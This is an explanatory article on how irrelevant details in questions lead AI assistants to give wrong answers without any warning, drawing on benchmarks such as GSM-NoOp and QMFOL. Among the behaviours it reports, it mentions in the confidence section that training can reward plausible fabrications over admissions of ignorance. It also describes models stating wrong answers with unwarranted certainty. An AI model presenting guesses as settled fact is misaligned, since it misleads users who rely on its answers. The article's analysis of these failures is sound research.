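# Silent wrong answers from AI assistants when a question contains irrelevant details

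## What a silent wrong answer is

A silent wrong answer is a wrong answer that an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, presents as if it were right. The assistant does not refuse, show an error message, express doubt or remark that the question looked unusual. An irrelevant detail, meaning a statement in the question that does not change the correct answer, can cause a silent wrong answer. Researchers also call such details distractors, red herrings or irrelevant context.

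A question about coins shows the pattern. Someone tosses a fair coin 12 times, and the first two tosses come up heads. What is the chance of at least 10 heads in all? The remaining 10 tosses must include at least 8 heads. Those tosses have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 equally likely outcomes, of which 45 contain exactly 8 heads, 10 contain exactly 9, and one contains 10. That makes 56 favourable outcomes, so the chance is 56/1,024 = 7/128, or about 5.5%.

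DeepSeek V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave that answer. When Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, added the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives", the model answered 7/32. That is about 22%, four times the correct value. Since 7/32 equals 56/256, and eight tosses can fall in 256 ways, the model may have counted the favourable cases correctly and divided by the wrong total. This is a guess, because Rajeev and colleagues print only the two answers for this question, without any working. It is also unclear whether the reply contained a warning. If it didn't, a student who did not already know the answer could not have told that it was wrong, because a wrong fraction in lowest terms looks just like a right one. The result dates from early 2025 and does not show how a current model would do on the same question.

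### Why a wrong answer reads as well as a right one

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each next token, which may be only part of a word). It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that no statement in this material is labeled true or false. The training data contain only examples of fluent language. Spelling and the matching of brackets follow regular patterns, so large models rarely get them wrong. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has to give one will write something that looks like a date.

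Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a rough lower bound. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Answering the coin question takes no obscure fact, but Kalai and colleagues also list questions that differ a good deal from anything in the training data, such as "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" A probability problem that ends in a remark about cats looks closer to that case.

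Researchers dispute whether developers could ever eliminate such errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid them on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers could easily build a model that never states a falsehood by giving it a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it respond "I don't know" to everything else. Such a model would be of little use, but it illustrates that a model can decline to answer the questions that will always be beyond it.

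A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps often help. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company, went through the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. The working they quote omits one of the Es, but this doesn't affect the count of Ds. The model generates its steps word by word, as it does all its text, so a wrong step appears in the same orderly prose as a right one.

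Most of what anyone knows about these errors comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to score many models in the same way. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) observe that most benchmark problems resemble exam problems and contain only the information needed to solve them, whereas real problems usually come with facts that may or may not matter. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

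### Outcomes and rates

Scoring replies only as right or wrong doesn't show whether a wrong reply contained any sign of its error, which is what a user would most like to know. The table below lists the possible outcomes and illustrates each with a reply to the coin question. A flag is any wording in the reply that tells the user that something in the question or answer needs checking. The counts are invented, for an imaginary assistant that receives 200 questions, each with an irrelevant detail.

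| Outcome | What the user might see | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Right, unflagged | "The probability is 7/128." | 130 |
| Right, flagged | "7/128. The sentence about cats has no bearing on this." | 14 |
| Wrong, flagged | "7/32, but please check how I counted the outcomes." | 10 |
| Wrong, unflagged (a silent wrong answer) | "The probability is 7/32." | 30 |
| Refusal | "I can't answer this question." | 12 |
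| Technical error | A time-out message | 4 |

Refusals and technical errors are visible failures. They cost the user time, but nobody mistakes a time-out message for a probability.

The rate of silent wrong answers is the number of wrong, unflagged answers divided by the number of questions, here 30/200, or 15%. The share of wrong answers that are silent is the same number divided by the number of wrong answers, here 30/40, or 75%. If the developer halves both kinds of wrong answer, leaving 15 silent and 5 flagged, the rate falls to 7.5% but the share stays at 75%. If the developer instead gets the assistant to add warnings to 20 of the 30 silent wrong answers, the rate falls to 5% and the share to 25%, although the assistant still gives 40 wrong answers.

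An assistant could also bring both figures to zero by appending "please check this" to every reply, but the user would then learn nothing from the warning. So neither figure is very informative without a count of the right answers it flags.

The published measures closest to a rate of silent wrong answers are mostly called "hallucination rate", a name that covers several different fractions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) divides wrong answers by all questions. This comes close to the rate of silent wrong answers, but the scoring uses only the multiple-choice option the model selected, so an error with a caveat counts the same as an error without one. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including partly right answers and abstentions (responses that decline to give a definite answer or ask for clarification). *MedMemoryBench*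 (2026), a test of AI memory in healthcare, measures the proportion of incorrect responses that contain no refusal. This resembles the share of wrong answers that are silent, but the test finds refusals by searching for set phrases, such as a statement that the available information is insufficient. It would miss a remark that one sentence in the question looks out of place.

A model's error rate depends heavily on which fraction is used. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a benchmark of factual questions that counts unattempted questions separately from right and wrong answers. OpenAI reports that on this benchmark its older model o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was two points more accurate, but its error rate was higher by all three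 fractions: 75% against 26% of all questions, 99% against 33% by the *AA-Omniscience* formula, and 76% against 54% of attempted questions.

Another benchmark, *KGHaluBench* (2026), has a similar pair of small models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the facts 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer more often. However, few people would keep using an assistant that declined as often as GPT-oss-20B, which turned down 56% of the questions in that test.

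None of these counts has a separate category for wrong answers that carry a warning. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) treats warnings as a form of abstention, which it defines to include caveats and remarks about what is wrong with the question. A second language model classifies the replies, and it agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check what each paper counted.

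### Irrelevant details and other defects

Much of the research on unreliable answers is about questions with defects other than irrelevant details. Shi and colleagues give a clear example of such a detail. Their original problem is to find Jessica's age now, given that she is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years. The answer is 24. They then add that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, which doesn't change the answer. The added sentence is also odd, because it makes the father 14 when Claire was born. A reply that gave 24 and mentioned this would be right and flagged, and arguably better than a bare 24.

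A false premise is an untrue statement that the question takes for granted, as in "Which of Mars's three moons is the largest?" (Mars has two). Questions about things that do not exist also have a false premise if they take the thing's existence for granted. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed.

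A question with a missing fact leaves out something the answer depends on, though nothing it states is false. Kirichenko and colleagues use the query "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which nobody can answer without the dog's weight. An ambiguous question leaves it unclear what the user wants to know. For example, "How far is Cambridge from the airport?" could refer to Cambridge in England or in Massachusetts, and to any of several airports.

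An invented source is a fault in the reply and can occur even when the question is sound. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title and a year, and all three answers were wrong.

These distinctions matter because they change what the assistant should reply. It should abstain, ask for the weight or correct the premise when asked about the dog or the moons, but it should answer 24 when asked for Jessica's age. Asking the user to clarify the father's age would also be a failure, though a mild and visible one. A high score for abstaining on unanswerable questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle irrelevant details, and a low score does not prove that it can't. Real questions can also combine these defects. If the dog question also mentioned that she is brown and sleeps on the sofa, it would have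 two irrelevant details and a missing fact.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

People often describe a silent wrong answer as a confident one, and the word has at least three meanings in this field.

Stated confidence is the level of certainty given in a model's answer, in words ("I'm fairly certain") or as a number ("90%"). In a silent wrong answer, stated confidence is either high or absent.

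Internal uncertainty is how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words or answers. Users normally do not see it, but for a multiple-choice question, a researcher with access to the probabilities can read it from those assigned to A, B, C and D. Kalai and colleagues reprint plots showing that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, and less closely after later training.

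A model's confidence is harder to judge from free text. The model may divide its probability among "7/128", "0.0547" and "about 5.5%", which are the same answer. A high probability on the final figure can also follow a shaky derivation. Once the working contains "56/256 =", almost any competent model will put nearly all its probability on 7/32, however doubtful the step that produced the 256.

How certain the prose sounds is a third thing, and a reply can sound certain without claiming to be. Exact details add to this impression. Kalai and colleagues note that a model guessing at a date tends to write "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be more honest. Training may strengthen the effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose ratings guide a model's later training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication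 can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday on three separate occasions, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The three different answers suggest that the model's probabilities were widely spread, yet each reply was just a date, with no stated confidence. A user who asked only once would not have seen that the answer varied.

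## How often an irrelevant detail spoils the answer

Researchers measure the effect of an irrelevant detail by giving a model the same questions with and without it. The accuracy loss is the drop in the share of correct answers, in percentage points. Published losses range from less than one point to more than 65. In all the tests described here, researchers graded only the final answer, so the losses don't show how many of the errors were silent.

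### Early tests with school arithmetic

Both of the best-known early tests draw on GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four basic operations. For the first, GSM-IC, Shi and colleagues picked 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They added one irrelevant sentence to each, varying whether it was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected with a person in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem. The combinations produced 58,052 questions, of which they used 4,000.

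The main model tested was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. When prompted to write out its steps, it solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of those with an added irrelevant sentence. A second OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, fell from 80.0% to 68.4%.

In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the model must work out how much she will spend on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48, for six bars. The irrelevant detail added to the problem is that Maria's neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. In one reply, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, without using the 10. In another, after being prompted to break the problem into parts, it used both the 10 and the 12 and answered $960. A reader might well question $960 for a year's soap, but $96 looks plausible.

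Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy most when they were on the same topic as the problem. Accuracy was 63.1% with an on-topic sentence and 80.7% with an off-topic one, such as a remark about somebody's shoe size. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbor of a character in the problem (68.3% against 76.6%). The size of the number in the sentence mattered less (70.2% against 74.6%).

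The model solved only six of the 100 problems with every added sentence. This is less bad than it sounds, because the 4,000 questions contain about 40 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 95% chance on each version would get all 40 right only 13% of the time. The 95.0% starting accuracy also overstates the model's ability, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that it could already solve under some prompt. On a wider set of GSM8K problems, the same prompt scored 60.3%. Some of the chosen 100 were probably problems the model could only just solve, and almost any change of wording might have made it fail on those. That could explain part of the 23-point loss, but hardly the gap between on-topic and off-topic sentences.

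Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Symbolic*, found much larger losses. The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For a variant called GSM-NoOp ("no operation"), they added a statement that looks relevant but does not affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The task is to work out how many kiwis he has.

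The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the small kiwis still count. Two models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The reply from o1-mini includes the mistaken step, "We need to subtract them from the Sunday total", but it is a silent wrong answer because nothing in it indicates that this is a matter of interpretation.

Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had the largest drop, from 83.7% of problems solved on GSM8K to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp. The widely repeated figure of "up to 65%" comes from this drop and is in percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 95.2% to 63.1%. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was the most robust of the strong models, falling from 94.9% to 77.4%. Changing the names and numbers accounts for little of these drops, since GPT-4o still scored 94.9% on the templates without the irrelevant statement.

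The added length of the questions doesn't explain the losses either. Mirzadeh and colleagues also made versions with two extra clauses that did affect the answer, such as a further price band and a discount on a phone bill. These problems are harder than the originals, yet o1-preview solved 94.0% of them. Its accuracy was much lower when a question contained a single irrelevant clause.

### Whether the added clauses were irrelevant

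People who write math problems usually include a number for a reason. Someone who mentions that five kiwis were small may be hinting that they don't count, and a solver who leaves them out of the total is guessing what the questioner meant. On this view, GSM-NoOp measures how models interpret ambiguous questions much more than whether they can reason.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, tests this objection. Apple did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, so the replication had to use new ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause meant to be irrelevant for each of 1,000 template questions, and 945 were usable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then classified each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and rated only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) truly irrelevant.

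On the unfiltered questions, the losses were close to those in the original paper. On the 117 questions that passed the filter, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, and none of these losses was statistically distinguishable from zero. Newer training cannot explain GPT-4o's improvement, because the test used the version that was current when the original paper came out.

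Some of the rejected clauses did matter. In one, a review changes three of a basketball player's baskets from three points to two, which plausibly changes his total. A model that adjusted the total would have been right, but the unfiltered test would have marked it wrong. Other rejections are harder to defend. One clause says that "last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each", and few people would use last season's weight to answer a question about this season's bags. Yet the auditor kept a clause about days off someone took in an earlier month. Claude Opus also audited the clauses and kept 36% of them. The two models agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The losses were indistinguishable from zero with either model's filtering.

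A more serious weakness is that both auditors are language models. If models tend to misread the same clauses, GPT-5.5 would label as ambiguous exactly the clauses that mislead Claude and GPT-4o, and the filter would remove most of the errors whether or not a person would find the clauses ambiguous. Human judges could settle whether they are. The sample is also small. With 117 questions, each one changes the score by 0.85 points, so the result rules out a loss of 30 points but not one of three or four.

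Mirzadeh and colleagues instead argue that models imitate solution steps from their training data, where nearly every statement in a problem is relevant to the solution, and so turn statements into operations without understanding them. For example, they report that models often interpret "discount" as multiplication, whatever the context.

Their best evidence against the ambiguity reading comes from a follow-up experiment in which the model saw eight solved examples from GSM-NoOp before the test question. Each solution ignored the irrelevant statement in its problem. If a model had been subtracting the small kiwis only because the question's intent was unclear, these examples should have corrected the error. Llama 3 8B's accuracy barely changed, from 18.6% to 19.2%, and that of Phi-3-medium, another Microsoft model, fell from 29.4% to 22.6%. Ambiguity alone does not explain these results,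 but both are fairly small models from 2024, and the results may not extend to GPT-4o.

In a second version, the eight examples were solved variants of the test question without the irrelevant statement. These hardly helped Llama 3 8B or Phi-3-medium, but they raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, which was weaker on the original problems, from 16.2% to 62.5%. Mistral may have copied the pattern of the examples, which happened to give the right answer here. If so, copying examples can sometimes prevent errors from irrelevant details as well as cause them.

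The 65-point figure is probably not a fair estimate of the effect of a truly irrelevant detail, since nobody outside Apple can check how many of the original clauses were ambiguous. But ambiguity only partly excuses the replies. When it is unclear whether the small kiwis count, a model could give 190 and add that the total would be 185 without them, so the user would know about the choice.

### What "300%" meant for the cat facts

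Rajeev and colleagues, whose remark about sleeping cats caused DeepSeek V3 to get the coin question wrong, also tested reasoning models on 225 math problems from nine sources, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. They reported that irrelevant sentences increased the likelihood of a wrong answer by more than 300%. DeepSeek R1 got 1.5% of the problems wrong without the added sentences and 4.5% wrong with them, or about three problems and about ten. The second rate is 300% of the first, which is an increase of 200%. A smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output went from about 2.8% wrong to 8.0%.

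There were three irrelevant sentences: some advice about saving at least 20% of one's earnings, the remark about cats, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" The 4.5% counts a problem as a failure if any of the three led to a wrong answer. This gives R1 three chances to go wrong on every problem, and reasoning models make occasional mistakes even when nobody interferes with the question. If R1 had an independent 1.5% chance of error on each attempt, three attempts at the plain problem would include at least one error in

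1 − 0.985<sup>3</sup> ≈ 4.4%

of cases, which is almost the whole reported effect. Real errors cluster on the harder problems, so the figure for three plain attempts would be lower than this, somewhere between 1.5% and 4.4%. Rajeev and colleagues describe their baseline as a rate over ten runs per problem, and the description does not mention a comparison with an equal number of plain retries. If they did make one, the threefold rise stands. If they compared three chances with one, some of the rise, perhaps most of it, comes from the extra chances.

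The results for single sentences are smaller but easier to interpret, because each compares one attempt with the sentence to one attempt without it. R1's error rate was 1.7 times its rate without the sentence for the first sentence, 1.0 times for the second and 2.0 times for the third, or about 2.6%, 1.5% and 3.0% of problems. If the numbering follows the order in which Rajeev and colleagues list the sentences, the second is the cat fact, which did not raise R1's error rate, even though they write in their abstract that it more than doubles the chance of an error. The factor of 2.0 would then belong to the question about 175, which suggests a wrong answer and is closer to a misleading hint than to a stray fact.

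The irrelevant sentences changed the length of R1's replies far more often than their correctness. The reply was over one and a half times as long as the reply to the original question in 28.0% of cases, and over twice as long in 16.2%. Some of this would happen anyway, since a reasoning model's replies to the same question usually vary in length. But longer replies take more time and cost more for users who pay by the word, even when the answer is right.

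### Models in 2026

Formal logic avoids the argument about small kiwis, because a researcher can construct a rule that provably doesn't affect the answer. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test of this kind. A program generates a set of linked rules and a conclusion. A language model puts them into English, as statements about food, animals, university students or mathematics, and a separate theorem-proving program confirms that the English version still has the intended answer. The model being tested then labels the conclusion True, False or Unknown, where Unknown means that the rules neither prove nor disprove it.

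The irrelevant rules share at least one term with the real ones but leave the label of every possible conclusion unchanged. If a real rule is about perishable food that is served hot, an irrelevant one might link perishable food to a new property that doesn't affect the conclusions. Zheng and colleagues gave eight models 576 tasks at each of five levels, with 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 irrelevant rules. Two of the models, one from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, had their reasoning mode switched off. The numbers of wrong answers below are calculated from the published percentages.

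| Model | Correct, no irrelevant rules | Correct, 20 irrelevant rules | Wrong answers out of 576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% | 2 → 7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1% | 96.4% | 11 → 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4% | 89.8% | 44 → 59 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 87.9% | 16 → 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% | 81 → 135 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1% | 54.7% | 184 → 261 |
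| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 87.7% | 66.2% | 71 → 195 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 50.4% | 134 → 286 |

Irrelevant rules hardly affected Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at high effort. With five irrelevant rules, GPT-5.4 made one fewer mistake than with none, and Gemini made seven instead of two, an increase small enough to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also at high effort, lost more than nine points, and Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lost 26. By 2026, the best models did nearly as well on this test with irrelevant rules as without them, but others in wide use did not.

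Twenty irrelevant rules make the task about 600 tokens longer, so Zheng and colleagues tested whether length alone lowered scores. They padded the tasks that had no irrelevant rules with 600 tokens of the phrase "Unimportant Content". Qwen3-32B scored 75.7%, only a point below its normal result, so nearly all of the drop with the extra rules came from their content.

Many of the errors in this test would look like caution to a user. Across all levels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 30% of the false conclusions Unknown. That label means the rules don't settle whether a conclusion is true or false, but these conclusions can be proved false from the rules, so Unknown is as wrong as True would be.

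In a November paper, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) report milder effects. They tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, most of them small enough for a home computer. Each task had a chain of four rules (if A then B, if B then C, and so on), with random labels in place of meaningful words. The researchers mixed in between 1 and 128 irrelevant rules, doubling the number each time, and ran 20 trials at each level.

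With 32 irrelevant rules, 15 of the 16 models still got at least 95% of the trials right. The other, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 90% (two errors in 20 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%). A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 dropped to 65% with 64 rules, and three other models scored 80% with 128 rules. Nine models stayed at 95% or above at every rule count.

Part of this stability may come from the test's design, because the correct answer in the irrelevant-rule test is always True and a model that always answers True gets full marks. When Islam and colleagues inserted a premise that contradicted the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct, the seven models trained to give short answers without reasoning scored almost exactly zero, and usually answered True. The prompt did not tell the models to answer "Indeterminate" for contradictions, so this scoring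 may be unfair. Even so, a perfect score with 128 irrelevant rules is weak evidence that these seven models can tell relevant rules from irrelevant ones.

The strongest models in these tests date from the first half of 2026. The companies behind them have since released newer models, whose behavior these tests did not measure.

### Reconciling small losses with large ones

The most important factor seems to be how closely the detail is tied to the problem. In the test by Islam and colleagues, the irrelevant rules share no terms with the chain that leads to the answer, so a model can start from the given fact, follow the matching labels and ignore the rest. In QMFOL, the irrelevant rules share terms with the real ones and suggest false lines of reasoning. That may be why Qwen3-32B lost 26 points with 20 irrelevant rules, while much smaller models were largely unaffected by 32 in the other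 test. The gap of more than 17 points between on-topic and off-topic sentences in GSM-IC fits this explanation, as does the padding experiment. A fact about cats at the end of a probability question gives the model nothing to calculate with, whereas the detail about five small kiwis includes a number, a unit and the word "but".

Difficulty also matters. Most models score near 100% on a four-step chain, and they can spend some effort on irrelevant rules and still finish. The QMFOL tasks go up to 20 steps, with up to 20 additional conditions and alternatives attached to the rules, and several models were already making many mistakes before the irrelevant rules were added. But difficulty doesn't explain every drop, since GPT-4o solved almost all of the plain kiwi-style problems and still lost 32 points when the extra clauses were added. That drop probably has more to do with whether the clauses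 were really irrelevant, which is disputed.

The clearest evidence about differences between models concerns reasoning, because QMFOL tests two models with it on and off. GPT-5.4 lost 1.7 points with high reasoning effort and 13.4 without reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 2.6 points with reasoning and 21.5 without. The larger losses are more relevant to the many people who use assistants in fast modes that do little or no reasoning. But reasoning doesn't guarantee a good result, as Qwen3-32B had its reasoning on and did worst of all the models. In the test by Islam and colleagues, some models without reasoning also handled irrelevant details better than some with it.

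The same behavior can look better or worse depending on the scoring rule. The error rate rises if a problem counts as failed when any one of three irrelevant sentences leads to a wrong answer. The success rate falls if a problem counts as solved only when the assistant answers all 40 versions correctly. These rates should not be compared directly with an ordinary average.

These results suggest that a leading 2026 model working at full effort loses perhaps zero to three points to demonstrably irrelevant details, at least in school arithmetic and formal logic. Weaker models, and strong ones without reasoning, can lose 10 to 25 points when the details are entangled with the problem. These ranges need testing before anyone applies them to contracts or medical notes, where the relevant facts are harder to identify and no theorem prover can confirm that a detail makes no difference. Shi and colleagues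 tested code-davinci-002 on questions about written reports of football games, which naturally contain surplus facts, and it answered 67.4% correctly. They had no versions of the reports without the surplus facts for comparison, so it's unclear how much those facts lowered the score.

### Points lost and errors multiplied

The same result can sound trivial or alarming depending on how a paper reports it. The table gives three measures for each of six results from the tests above: the accuracy loss in percentage points, that loss as a share of previously correct answers, and the factor by which wrong answers increased.

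| Model and test | Correct before → after | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost | Wrong answers multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, GSM-NoOp | 12.1% → 4.7% | 7.4 | 61% | 1.1 |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM-NoOp | 83.7% → 18.0% | 65.7 | 78% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o, GSM-NoOp | 95.2% → 63.1% | 32.1 | 34% | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek R1, any of three sentences | 98.5% → 95.5% | 3.0 | 3% | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, QMFOL, 20 rules | 85.9% → 76.6% | 9.4 | 11% | 1.7 |
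| Gemini 3.1 Pro, QMFOL, 20 rules | 99.7% → 98.8% | 0.9 | 1% | 3.5 |

Over 1,000 such tasks, a user would get about nine extra wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 94 from Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though Gemini looks about twice as fragile in the last column. A user can learn little from a multiplied error rate without knowing the starting rate. The "300%" figure was repeated much more widely than "from 1.5% to 4.5%" was likely to be.

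Such factors are also unstable when errors are rare. Gemini's factor is 3.5 because its errors rose from two to seven. If it had started with one error, the factor would have been 7, and if it had started with three, 2.3.

Drops in percentage points are most misleading for weak models. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, lost only 7.4 points on GSM-NoOp, but its original score was only 12.1, so it lost more than half of its correct answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues remark that newer models declined more than older ones. This is broadly true in points, since Gemma 2 27B lost 59.7 and the older Mistral 7B lost 28.3. As a share of the problems they could originally solve, though, the losses are nearly the same, at 67% and 64%. The newer model's larger drop in points is not evidence that it was easier to distract, because it had more correct answers to lose.

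When accuracy is near 100%, the change in percentage points can understate a drop that matters. A rise from two errors to seven in 576 tasks lowers accuracy by only 0.9 points, but it multiplies the errors by 3.5. A user who has seen hundreds of correct answers in a row may stop checking and miss the additional errors. For that user, the factor of 3.5 describes the change better, provided that it holds in a larger sample.

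All three measures compare totals, so the accuracy loss somewhat understates how many answers an irrelevant detail spoils. In QMFOL, Zheng and colleagues found tasks that a model got wrong without irrelevant rules and right with them. GPT-5.4, for example, marked a false conclusion about web-footed animals as Unknown, then labeled it correctly after five irrelevant rules were added to the premises. Changes from right to wrong were more common overall, but each change from wrong to right cancels one of them in the total.

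## How the detail enters the reasoning

Scores for final answers show that irrelevant details lead to errors, but not where in a solution the errors start. Take an invented problem. A school buys 6 boxes of 15 notebooks. Eight of the notebooks have blue covers. The teachers hand out 40 notebooks. How many are left? The answer is 90 − 40 = 50. A model that makes use of the blue covers might write:

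1. The school has 6 × 15 = 90 notebooks.
2. Eight of them have blue covers, so 90 − 8 = 82 are left.
3. The teachers hand out 40, so 82 − 40 = 42 are left.

The solution first goes wrong at step 2, where it subtracts because of an irrelevant fact about color. Step 3 carries the wrong total into the conclusion. The arithmetic in all three steps is correct, so checking it with a calculator would not reveal the error.

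Before step 2, the model reads the sentence about blue covers and gives it some weight when calculating the next words. The written solution doesn't show this. Researchers can study steps 2 and 3 from the text of a reply, but they have to look inside the network to study the weighting.

### Errors in real solutions

*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a model's error on a problem in which Toula buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330, a total of $694. The researchers put the sentence "The tree will cost $90 to plant." before the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, added up the pastries correctly, then added the tree and answered $784. The mistake came before any arithmetic, because the reply's opening sentence already described the task as finding the cost of "the tree and the pastries".

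In another case, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white, so the correct total is 3 bolts. The added sentence is about teachers who use a whiteboard in each of their two daily lessons. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's output calculated that each teacher uses 4 bolts a day, assumed there were 10 teachers, and answered 40.

Of nine wrong answers in an appendix to the paper, only three treat the added sentence as part of the problem. Five show no sign of it. OpenAI's o3, for example, counted the years from age 23 to age 34 as 12 instead of 11, a common mistake that it might have made anyway. In the ninth, the model ignored too much. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute when, 40% of the way through, a 20-minute restart forces her to begin again. The total is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. The added sentence was about a man stuck in traffic. Gemini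 2.5 Pro left out the traffic, but it also left out the first attempt and the restart, calling it all "extra information designed to be distracting", and answered 100. The nine examples are hand-picked, so the proportions mean little, but they show that an irrelevant detail can lead to a wrong answer even when the model correctly dismisses it.

### Telling a wrong path from bad arithmetic

Free-text solutions are slow to read and hard to grade automatically. To avoid these difficulties, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GSM-DC, a set of computer-generated problems, in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* Each problem starts as a graph, in which every node is a quantity and an arrow runs from each quantity to those that depend on it. The arrows never form a loop, so the quantities can always be calculated in order. In one of the simplest problems, the Arts Campus has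 3 T&T Supermarkets and Science Park has one more Zion Market than that. The question is how many Zion Markets Science Park has, and the answer is 4.

The program then adds irrelevant quantities. For example, it may add that the Arts Campus has two more Seafood City Supermarkets than Science Park has Zion Markets. This quantity depends on the answer, but the answer doesn't depend on it, and the same holds for every branch the program adds. There was argument about whether the small kiwis mattered, but there can be none about these extra facts. The program uses templates to turn the graph into sentences, then shuffles the relevant and irrelevant ones together.

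Because the program knows the graph, it can grade the working as well as the answer. Path accuracy is the share of solutions that use every quantity they need and no others, whatever the arithmetic. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be right. A third score looks only at the final answer. In one published failure, GPT-4o-mini picked the right quantities in the right order but miscalculated 3 − 4. It got full marks for the path and none for the steps. (GSM-DC uses arithmetic modulo 5, in which numbers wrap around after 4, so 3 − 4 is 4. The model wrote 0.)

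Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and 1 to 15 irrelevant quantities, using 100 problems for each combination of the two. Every prompt included five worked examples and a list of which quantities could depend on which. On five-step problems, increasing the number of irrelevant quantities from one to 15 reduced step accuracy from 43% to 19% for xAI's Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues call GPT-4.1's decline steeper. Both models lost 24 percentage points, but this was 92% of GPT-4.1's starting accuracy and 56% of Grok-3-Beta's.

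A solution fails on step accuracy if it contains a single bad step, so these figures do not mean that GPT-4.1 gave 98 wrong answers out of 100. The final-answer scores stayed relatively high, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the strict answer format that the models learned from the examples. Another likely reason is that arithmetic modulo 5 has only five possible answers, so a model with faulty working will still be right about a fifth of the time by luck. The unfamiliar arithmetic probably lowers step accuracy too, with or without irrelevant quantities.

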